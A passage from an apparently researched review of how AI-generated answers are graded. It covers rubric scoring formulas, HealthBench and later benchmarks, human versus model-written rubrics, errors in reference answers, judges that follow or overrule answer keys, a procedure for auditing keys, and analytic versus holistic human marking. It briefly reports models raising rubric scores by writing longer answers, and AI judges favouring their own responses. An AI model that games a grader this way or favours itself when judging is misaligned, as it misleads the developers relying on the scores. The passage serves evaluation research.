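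| Tilt and longer days | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| The same, plus the claim about distance | 7/14 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Blank page | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 0/10 = 0 |

The two formulas always rank answers to a single question the same way, because one score is a fixed rescaling of the other. The rankings can differ when a developer averages scores over many questions. Under the first formula, heavy penalties push scores closer together and raise the scores of answers that avoid them. If the writer added a −6 criterion that no answer triggered, the first answer's score would rise from 0.79 to 17/20, or 0.85, though the answer is the same, while its net score would stay at 0.70.

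A different weakness of the net formula is that the score depends on how the criteria are worded. If the writer replaces the penalty with +4 for *not* claiming that the Earth is closer to the Sun, the net score becomes 11/14 and a blank page earns 4/14. Akyürek and colleagues use the net formula for overall scores and the other formula for comparing categories of criteria, because a category may contain only penalties, leaving the net formula no positive points to divide by.

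Neither formula can account for an error that no criterion covers. If the answer also says that the whole world has summer in June, the scores stay at 11/14 and 7/10, and reweighting the four criteria would not penalize the mistake.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, became a model for many later rubric sets. It has 5,000 conversations about health. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria by hand. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 that physicians agreed on recur across many. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for things that a good answer should avoid. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

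HealthBench uses the net formula, according to Akyürek and colleagues, who based their own scoring on it. A bad enough answer can score below zero, and the method limits scores to the range from 0 to 1 only after averaging over all the questions, so a harmful answer can cancel credit the model earned on other questions.

*GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its writers gave no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another. GAPS derives its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the reasons easier to trace but limits the rubric to what the guidelines cover.

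Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements on the 34 shared criteria. Physicians applying the same criterion to the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clarifying the task may therefore help more than rewording the criteria, although missing context and ambiguity also explained only about 3% of the variation. The study can't show how much specific criteria would help, because all 34 are general enough to reuse.

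In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether real rubrics overlook errors as the one about summer does. They had the model o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then had other models make copies of the answers with one error planted in each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. These other models did not work from the criteria. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read 117 pairs of answers and judged in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

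The most common result was a tie between the original and the altered copy. With each tie counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least, although the reviewers agreed these were serious. A rubric writer can foresee that an answer might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but can't list every wrong number.

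Specific criteria did better than general ones. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts, and the share of hard pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. They also added a HealthBench criterion for each type of error they had planted. The judge then flagged 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but it also often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

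Planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and some of the original answers may already have contained errors. The method is still a good way to carry out the last step of the drafting procedure. A developer can plant a few errors in good answers and check whether the score drops.

### What later expert rubrics changed

Several later sets put more effort into checking the criteria. For PRBench, a second expert reviewed each rubric, an automated check looked for breaches of the drafting rules, and independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Those experts judged only the criteria already listed, so the figure does not measure whether the rubrics were complete. For *LexRubric*, three legal experts worked on each question in separate rounds. Each earned $44 to $74 per question, so one reference answer and its rubric cost roughly $130 to $220.

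Other developers changed how the criteria combine. Under HealthBench's formula, enough minor points can make up for a missing essential one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold. *FinProBench* has criteria for catastrophic failures, which lower the score however good the rest of the answer is. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, caps negative criteria at zero, so avoiding an error never earns points.

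HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. Without such an adjustment, a model can raise its score by writing more, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. But the benchmark's rubrics are short. Farrow and colleagues counted an average of 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in their HealthBench sample. The benchmark's scores separated the original answers from the altered ones hardly better than chance.

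Some projects also reuse criteria to save time. *FinProBench* writes a rubric for a professional role and then adapts it to each task. A task keeps 60% to 70% of the role's criteria, which cuts the work from about four hours to 35 minutes. Chen and colleagues describe a similar project that groups physicians' criteria into a library and picks the relevant ones for each question. The drawback is that criteria that suit many questions tend to be general. On HealthBench, question-specific criteria favoured the original answer over the altered copy 61% of the time, again counting ties as half, while general criteria did so only 54% of the time.

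### Rubrics by people and by models

The easiest option is to have the judge write its own rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each pair, working only from the instruction so that they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. Seven AI judges then tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with their own rubric and with the annotators' rubric. The table gives the percentage they got right.

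| AI judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Replacing a judge's own rubric with a human one added about 27 points for a typical judge, and all seven judges gained between 22 and 28. These pairs were chosen to mislead, and two of the judges did worse than guessing without a rubric, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. People supplied both the preferences and the rubrics, so some of the gain may reflect a shared view of what matters.

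When the judges wrote their own rubrics, using five different methods, 54% to 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

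Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four samples of its own rubric and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

The gap between the models' own rubrics and human ones was largest on safety. With the criteria applied the same way, Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of the safety pairs right using its own rubrics and 91.3% using human ones, and DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 31.3% to 95.0%. The human rubrics included criteria for when a model should refuse. Without such a criterion, a rubric can easily give the higher score to the answer that does what the user asked, which would explain why the judges did so much worse than chance with their own rubrics. Only 7% of the pairs, about 80, concern safety, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be sampling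 error.

Even with human rubrics, no judge scored much above 85%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to real ambiguity about which answer is better and partly to judges that misapply a correct rubric. In one case, the rubric required complete code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer for its better explanation. These rubrics had no weights, and the researchers suggest that adding them, or clearly separating essential from optional criteria, might prevent such mistakes.

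These results seem to conflict with ProofBench, where experts approved nearly all of Gemini's draft marking schemes. The results probably differ because Gemini worked from human-written solutions, while the judges in RubricBench had only the instruction. The RubricBench method that recovered the most human criteria also had human help, since it began with general criteria that people had chosen. A developer with little expert time would probably do best to have the experts say what a good answer requires and let a model turn that into separate criteria.

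## Obtaining and checking the reference answer

A reference answer can come from an expert, from a strong model or from the AI judge that will use it. Experts cost the most. For *No Free Labels*, specialists in business and finance helped write 160 questions with worked answers. Each question took about an hour, and reviewers checked every answer at least twice.

A model can draft the same answers in minutes, but then someone has to find the wrong ones. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, came with GPT-4's answers as the references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers checked 40 of these references and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

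area = ½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3.

GPT-4 wrote out this formula correctly, but miscalculated the sum as zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. An evaluator who trusted this reference answer would have failed every model that correctly answered 3. Newer models rarely get a sum like this wrong, but developers now test them on much harder questions, whose reference answers are harder to check.

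### Who writes the reference

*No Free Labels* compared references from different sources. Six models answered the 160 business questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose references the researchers had corrected. Three analysts labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. AI judges then saw pairs of one correct and one incorrect response and chose the more correct one. The table gives the judges' agreement with the analysts (Cohen's kappa).

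| Judge | Questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | It could answer | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | It could not | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | It could answer | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | It could not | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o graded with its own answers as the key, its agreement over all the questions rose from 0.47 to 0.64, but the gain came from questions it could already answer. On the others, its own answers didn't help and may have lowered agreement. The figure fell from 0.28 to 0.14, which could be chance because the margins of error there are about 0.15. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss that the key didn't help on the questions the judge can't answer, where it most needs one.

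A good answer key can sometimes make up for a weak judge. When the judges graded single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers. When they compared pairs of responses, GPT-4o did better, reaching 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Having a person check a model's draft may work nearly as well as having them write the reference from scratch. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared human-written references with GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed. Agreement was 0.69 when judges used the human-written references, 0.61 when they used the confirmed answers, and 0.46 when they had no reference. The difference between the first two was within the margin of error. The draft should preferably come from a model that is neither the judge nor under test, because judges favoured their own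 responses even more when they had also written the reference.

One weakness of the experiment is that the analysts could see the human references when they labelled the responses. Some of the agreement may come from sharing a document, as with ProofBench, where the experts and the judges used the same marking schemes. The effect is probably smaller here because the researchers chose questions with unambiguous answers.

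### Judges that answer first

Developers often pick a judge because it does well at the task. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models that answer well also judge well. Eleven models judged answers that three weaker models had given on 21 tasks.

Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question and judging answers to it once they allowed for whether the graded answer was correct. Without that adjustment, the link looked strong. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 as a judge where it knew the answer and 33 where it didn't. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were accepted. But judges also approved too many answers. On average, the share they approved was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.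 Questions that are too hard for the judge are usually too hard for weaker models as well, so most answers to them are wrong, and a judge that approves too many answers scores badly on them regardless of what it knows.

This doesn't invalidate the result in the table above. Every pair there had exactly one correct response, so a tendency to approve answers could not have affected the result.

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlation between answering and judging by 0.35 on average. They recommend the method because it lets a developer choose a judge by testing how well it answers. But a higher correlation does not imply higher accuracy, because a judge that grades strictly by its own answer will judge well where that answer is right and badly where it is wrong, as GPT-4o did. The method makes sense when the judge can solve nearly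 all of the questions, which is also when the developer least needs an answer key.

### When the key is wrong

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of good models the most. Suppose 10% of the references in a test are wrong, and no model happens to give any of those wrong answers. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly will score about 86%, a loss of more than nine points, while one that answers 70% correctly will score 63%, a loss of seven. A model can score above 90% only if it gives some of the same wrong answers as the key.

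That calculation assumes that the judge follows the key. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They used 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had given to physics questions from British school examinations and university textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark was used. Five AI judges then marked the same answers with no solution, with the true solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the judges, made the false solutions by changing the true ones mechanically, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying the result by ten. The table gives the average distance between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available.

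| AI judge | No solution | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

A false solution lowered every judge's accuracy far more than a true one raised it. The drop was mainly on correct answers, since a wrong answer usually doesn't match a false solution either. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the judges' errors were between about 0.04 and 0.12 with the true solution or none, and between 0.29 and 0.60 with the false one. For five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks.

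The judges' rankings held up better. Claude's rank correlation with the human marks fell from 0.885 with true solutions to 0.719 with false ones, which many developers would still consider respectable. Someone who validates a judge by correlation alone could therefore miss a key full of errors.

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily judges defer to the solution they are given. Yeadon and colleagues told the judges to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, and the judges had to give a mark without first working through the problem. But many developers set up their judges the same way because it is cheap.

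A plausible mistake in a reference seems to do more damage than an obvious one. For *No Free Labels*, people rewrote the human references to keep their style but reach a wrong result. Judges' agreement with the analysts dropped to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference and 0.50 when the reference was for an unrelated question. Judges can apparently detect and ignore an unrelated reference.

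### When the judge overrules the key

Some judges ignore the reference even when told to follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges on questions from four collections, replacing each correct answer with another of the same kind, such as one person's name with another's. The judges graded two responses to each question, one matching the original answer and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should reject the first and accept the second.

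On a collection of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses in line with the reference answer when given the original references. This fell to 49.8% when the references were replaced with randomly chosen ones, and GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the responses that matched the replacement. In one case from another collection, both the reference and the response named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge marked the response wrong on the grounds that the reference was incorrect and the enemy was Shere Khan.

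Judges overruled the reference most when they had a firm answer of their own. They did so more often on permanent facts than on fast-changing ones, and more often when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one. GPT-4o's figure on the science questions fell only to 77.1% when the replacement was a plausible wrong answer. The loss nearly disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given.

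Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with random replacements but reduced it with plausible ones.

GPT-5 was the exception, losing less than three points on every collection. The researchers treat this as a success because their test defines accuracy as agreement with the reference. But this result also means GPT-5 would follow the key even when the key is wrong. GPT-5.2, a later version, was among the judges most misled by the false physics solutions.

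The two sets of results are compatible if a judge is less likely to follow a key that conflicts with information it already has. A judge that hasn't done a calculation has little basis for rejecting a figure that is ten times too large, but it can recognize that Bing Russell was not Mowgli's enemy. Differences between models also affect the results, and neither study varied both the type of question and the wording of the instructions enough to separate these causes.

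When a judge disagrees with the key, the key may contain a mistake, or a fact may have changed since the judge was trained. A developer can't solve both problems just by telling the judge to trust the key more or less. It would be better to ask the judge for two verdicts: whether the response matches the key, and whether the key itself looks wrong. The first can set the score, and a person can look into the second.

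### When the key is incomplete

A reference can be perfectly correct and still leave out other correct answers, which the evaluator may then reject.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that an AI judge that saw only the listed references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 short answers to factual questions and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete. They also had people look up the facts behind a sample of answers from EVOUNA, a public dataset that labels answers by comparing them with references. About 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

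Errors that all point the same way can reverse a decision. Feng and colleagues looked at how developers choose between methods of estimating a model's confidence in its answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take a correct answer to which one method gives a confidence of 1.00 and a more cautious method gives 0.72:

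- Marked as correct, the answer adds (1 − 1)² = 0 to the first method's total and (0.72 − 1)² ≈ 0.08 to the second's, so the first looks better.
- Marked as wrong, it adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the first and (0.72 − 0)² ≈ 0.52 to the second, so the second looks better.

Each correct answer missing from the key therefore favours whichever method assigned it lower confidence. In a pilot with 141 answers, the methods that Feng and colleagues had chosen by exact match with the references seemed to beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239. Judged by human labels for the same answers, they were worse by 0.103. In a system that shows users only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen methods would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100, and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat with 255 new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was much smaller and could have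 been chance.

The remedy was a grader that normally accepts an answer if it matches a reference, because such matches are rarely wrong. If the answer doesn't match, the grader consults a short factual note compiled from Wikipedia. The program that writes the note is given the question but not the answer, so it can't look for evidence that suits the answer.

On new answers, this grader scored correct answers an average of 0.08 below full credit, while a judge that had only the references scored them 0.20 below. But the grader also gave wrong answers more credit, an average of 0.07 compared with the judge's 0.03. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers might reasonably stay with the reference-only judge.

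Yeadon and colleagues saw the same pattern in physics. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, and gave zero to 9 that the human markers had given full marks. When the judges were given the true solution, the first number fell to 2 but the second rose to 12. Questions that ask for a rough estimate were a typical source of wrongful zeros, as were answers rounded differently from the textbook, such as 9.361 yards instead of 9.4. A key that states an acceptable range would prevent many of these errors.

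### Valid solutions that take another route

A list of accepted answers can cover many short factual questions, but not every way of proving a theorem. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this problem in *When LLMs Help*, using 30 students' work on a five-part proof question from a university course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI grader each marked every submission. The AI grader, which had the rubric and the instructor's solution, used three copies of o3-mini, two to mark the work and one to choose between their results.

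The two teaching assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solutions 87% of the time. The AI grader agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the teaching assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the AI grader agreed with either of them only 33%.

Mahinpei and colleagues read the submissions that had caused disagreement. The AI grader sometimes gave a lower level because the student's approach differed from the instructor's. It also treated small errors as serious and required steps that the course allowed students to skip. The study doesn't report how often each problem occurred, and the AI grader always had the instructor's solution, so it's unclear how much harm the solution did. The sample is also small, and o3-mini is an old model. The study does establish that a grader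 can identify real mistakes and still give unreliable marks because it lacks information about the course's conventions.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) told its human graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, including one that takes a different route from the reference. The benchmark contains 272 university-level problems and more than 1,300 proofs by AI models. The graders were 48 experts, matched to problems in their own fields. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. The experts also revised the model-written rubrics until the rubrics matched how they actually graded.

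The rule works only if the grader can check an unfamiliar argument. The human graders in QEDBench had the training to do that, but AI judges may not. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. A judge that lenient would pass most valid alternatives, along with many invalid ones. The physics judges were also told to credit any alternative method that was clearly correct, but they still wrongly gave zero more often when they received the true solution.

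If the judge is weak, it is safer to add common alternative solutions to the key, as Gemini did with its separate chains of checkpoints for ProofBench. Old student work and answers from several different models are good sources of alternatives.

### When there is no settled answer

For some work, the only available key is expert opinion, and experts may disagree too much for their opinions to serve as one. Yeadon and colleagues had five experienced markers grade 55 sets of short physics essays. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, so one marker's ranking said almost nothing about another's. A related measure, the intraclass correlation, estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the essays and not from the markers or from noise. It was 0.035 for a single marker. Averaging k markers increases it to

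k × 0.035 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.035),

which is about 0.15 for five markers. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take about 110 markers. If the true value was zero, which the data allow, no number of markers would be enough. An AI judge that disagrees with marks like these may be no worse than the markers.

Proposals for research on AI safety are another example. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to know whether models can tell good proposals from bad ones, and they had to build a key from researchers' preferences. They did it in stages:

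1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals in answer to each of a set of research questions.
2. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for a question from 1 to 5, working alone, and said how confident they were.
3. They discussed their disagreements in two pairs, then revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart.

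They measured agreement by comparing each researcher with people in the other discussion pair, which was sensible because two people who have just discussed the proposals together are more likely to agree. Agreement was 53% before the discussion and 68% for the confident preferences after it. It was an estimated 77% on the final 92 pairs of proposals, and it was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Some of the disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct.

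Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the key on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten points, and almost none did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

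Even a perfect judge might not score 100% on such a key. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.77 when p is about 0.87. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a judge that always picked the better proposal would match the key about 87% of the time. The fair target for a model is therefore between 77% and 87%, still far above 60%.

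The filtering also limits what the key can measure, because it removed the pairs on which researchers were unsure or nearly indifferent. Those are probably the pairs where good judgement is hardest to find. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that the evaluators had too few resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the key records first impressions, and researchers might change some of their preferences after a day of reading.

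Later events can sometimes supply the reference answer in place of expert opinion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked them for proposals, and scored more than 90,000 proposals by how closely they matched papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. This kind of key needs no panel, but it records what researchers chose to do, which may not be what was most worth doing. An excellent idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. To check for this, *IdeaTaste* had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the key wasn't missing many good ones.

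### Auditing a key before use

A key deserves a test of its own before anyone grades with it. The studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. Have a qualified person answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key, then compare. People who read the reference first tend to find it convincing.
2. Run several strong models from different developers on every question. Where they agree with one another but not with the key, recheck the key. This is a cheap way to find likely errors, but it can't clear a key, because models often share mistakes.
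3. Write down what counts as a match: the rounding, the units, the level of detail and, for facts that change, the date on which the answer was true.
4. Collect real answers that the evaluator rejects and check a sample of them against independent sources. Add the correct ones to the key. Spend less time on accepted answers that match a reference, since these are wrong less often.
5. For proofs and other long work, give the evaluator a correct solution that takes a different route. If it loses marks, change the key or the instructions.
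6. Swap in a few false references and see what the judge does. A judge that follows them all will also follow the key's real errors, and one that rejects them all may reject a correct reference that surprises it.
7. Where the key rests on opinion, measure how well independent experts agree before using it, and report that figure beside the judge's score.

Checking a small random sample can expose a bad key. Fifteen of MT-Bench's 40 references were faulty, so a random sample of ten would have had about a 0.4% chance of including none of them. Showing that a key is good takes a larger sample. If a checker examines n random references and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Finding no errors in 60 references therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 5%, and finding none in 300 supports a claim that it is below 1%.

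Some errors in the reference answers will appear only after grading has begun, so the developer should save every response and verdict. When someone corrects a reference, the judge can then regrade the responses to that question, and the developer can see which earlier comparisons between models change.

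## Scoring by parts or as a whole

Once the criteria and reference answer are ready, the developer must decide whether the evaluator will score each criterion separately (analytic scoring) or give one score for the whole work (holistic scoring).

### The case for scoring the parts

With an analytic score, a student who gets 6 out of 10 can see which criteria they lost the four points on, and a developer can see whether a model lost points for stating wrong facts or for leaving facts out. A single overall score doesn't show this, and two evaluators who both award a 6 may have done so for opposite reasons.

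Fixed criteria also limit the effect of personal taste on scores. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, recount that the 53 readers in the 1961 study by Diederich and colleagues fell into five types, according to whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. A holistic score lets readers apply their own priorities without stating them.

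Markers may not know their own priorities. In *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), lecturers in one British university department gave exam essays a holistic mark and also recorded a level on each criterion. They had separately said how much each criterion should count. The researchers used machine learning on 3,436 answers to estimate how much each criterion had counted in practice, and these estimates ranked the top criteria differently than the lecturers had. The estimates are rough because criteria that usually rise and fall together are hard to separate, but the department could not have made the comparison from holistic marks alone.

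Explicit criteria can reduce prejudice too. *Can rubrics reduce grading bias*, an article from ASCD, an American association for educators, describes an experiment in which teachers assessed the same second-grader's story. The story mentioned a brother named either Dashawn or Connor, to suggest the writer was Black or white. On a vague scale (below, at or above grade level), teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level. When they used a rubric, the gap nearly disappeared. This is evidence for stating the criteria, but not necessarily for scoring them separately, because a holistic rubric also states its criteria.

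### Sadler's case for scoring the whole

Sadler (2009) argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that analytic scoring would give many works the wrong grade even if markers never made a mistake. His argument concerns open tasks, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, where good responses can differ greatly. He attributed the wrong grades to the list of criteria and the formula that combines them.

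Any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and thought he could have found more. Some works will therefore be excellent or poor for a reason the list leaves out. Sadler called a criterion "emergent" if a marker notices it only while reading. A marker who follows the rules strictly can't use it, because the students were told that only the listed criteria would count. Some qualities are also too hard to put into words for any list to include them.

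The usual formula adds up the criterion scores, so strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. With four criteria worth ten points each, an essay that scores 10, 10, 0 and 0 gets the same total as one that scores 5, 5, 5 and 5. A conjunctive rule instead requires a minimum level on every criterion, and a disjunctive rule requires a high enough level on any one. Sadler suspected that experienced markers use such rules without realizing it, and switch between them at different grades. A marker may reasonably give no credit for polish to an essay that doesn't address the question, while an additive rubric awards those points anyway.

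Adding up scores also ignores interactions, where the value of one quality depends on another. Confident writing improves a correct answer but makes a false one more misleading. Under a rubric with five points for accuracy and five for clear, confident writing, a confident falsehood would get half marks. The rubric's writer could add a rule for this pair, but six criteria have 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, too many to write a rule for each.

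Sadler also reported that markers who appear to score analytically often form an overall view first, then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. The breakdown looks like the reason for the grade, but the marker worked it out afterwards. This weakens the main advantage of analytic scoring, and a student who uses the breakdown to improve may be working on the wrong thing.

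These observations come from conversations with academics, and Sadler didn't count how often any of them occurred. He also admitted that traditional holistic marking has serious faults. A run of excellent essays can lower the mark of the average one that follows, markers drift towards leniency or severity as they work through a pile, and knowing the student can sway them. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* objects that supporters of holistic marking have shown the limits of formulas without showing that holistic marks do any better. That seems right, because when a list leaves out something important, a marker working without the list may miss it too.

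### Why studies of reliability disagree

Studies seem to disagree about whether analytic scoring is more reliable than holistic scoring. *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks* (Klein and colleagues, 1998) found that analytic scoring took much longer and made readers more consistent with one another, but that task totals were equally reliable under both methods. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) found that teachers agreed on grades more often when they graded analytically.

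*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) found no such advantage. Over four years, two independent assessors scored each undergraduate essay using either a holistic description of the grades (212 cases) or an analytic one (62 cases). They gave every essay both a holistic and an analytic score, whichever description they used, and the two scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors came closer to the essay's final grade than less experienced ones did.

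The lack of a difference may be partly because the same person gave both scores. An assessor who has just decided that an essay deserves 65 is unlikely to let the criterion scores add up to 52, and Sadler's markers said they avoided such mismatches on purpose. A study has to assign the two methods to different people to find out how much the scores differ when each method is used alone.

The word "analytic" covers several methods, from a checklist of yes-or-no items to a grid with a paragraph for each level. Ellison (2026) reviewed 63 studies in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* and noted that the variety of designs makes their effects hard to compare.

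The most useful explanation comes from data that Bouwer and colleagues collected. Thirty-four primary school pupils each wrote two letters to fictional companies about problems with promotions. The researchers randomly assigned untrained undergraduates to scoring methods. Eleven gave each letter a holistic score from 1 to 10, with five general criteria in mind, and thirteen used a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items. (Another twelve used sample texts, a method that belongs with anchor papers.) Each rater scored letters from only one of the two tasks. The table divides the variation in scores by source.

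| Source of variation | Holistic | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Some pupils write better than others | 23% | 28% |
| One task gets higher scores than the other | 6% | 0% |
| Some pupils do better on one task than on the other | 10% | 27% |
| Some raters are harsher than others | 35% | 8% |
| Everything else, including chance | 26% | 37% |

The holistic raters differed mainly in how harsh they were. Differences in harshness reduce the number of identical scores but don't change the order in which any one rater ranks the letters. When Bouwer and colleagues measured how consistently raters ordered the letters, they found no significant difference between the methods. The reliability of a single rater on the two tasks was 0.48 and 0.60 with holistic scoring, and 0.64 and 0.54 with the checklist. So a study that counts matching grades, as Jönsson and Balan's did, will tend to favour analytic scoring,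 while a study of rankings may find no difference.

The number of markers and tasks matters as well. Let P, T, I, R and E be the five percentages in the table, from top to bottom. If pupils do t tasks and m raters mark each task, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between pupils is

P / (P + T/t + I/t + (R + E)/(t × m)).

With one task and one rater, this gives 0.23 for holistic scoring and 0.28 for the checklist. With four raters, both methods reach 0.42. With twenty, holistic scoring reaches 0.55 and the checklist 0.49, because averaging many raters removes most of the differences in harshness. Extra raters don't fix the checklist's main weakness, which is that its scores depend heavily on the task. A checklist for one letter covers the details of that letter, so its scores are a weaker guide to how well the pupil would write another. The figures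 come from 34 pupils, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

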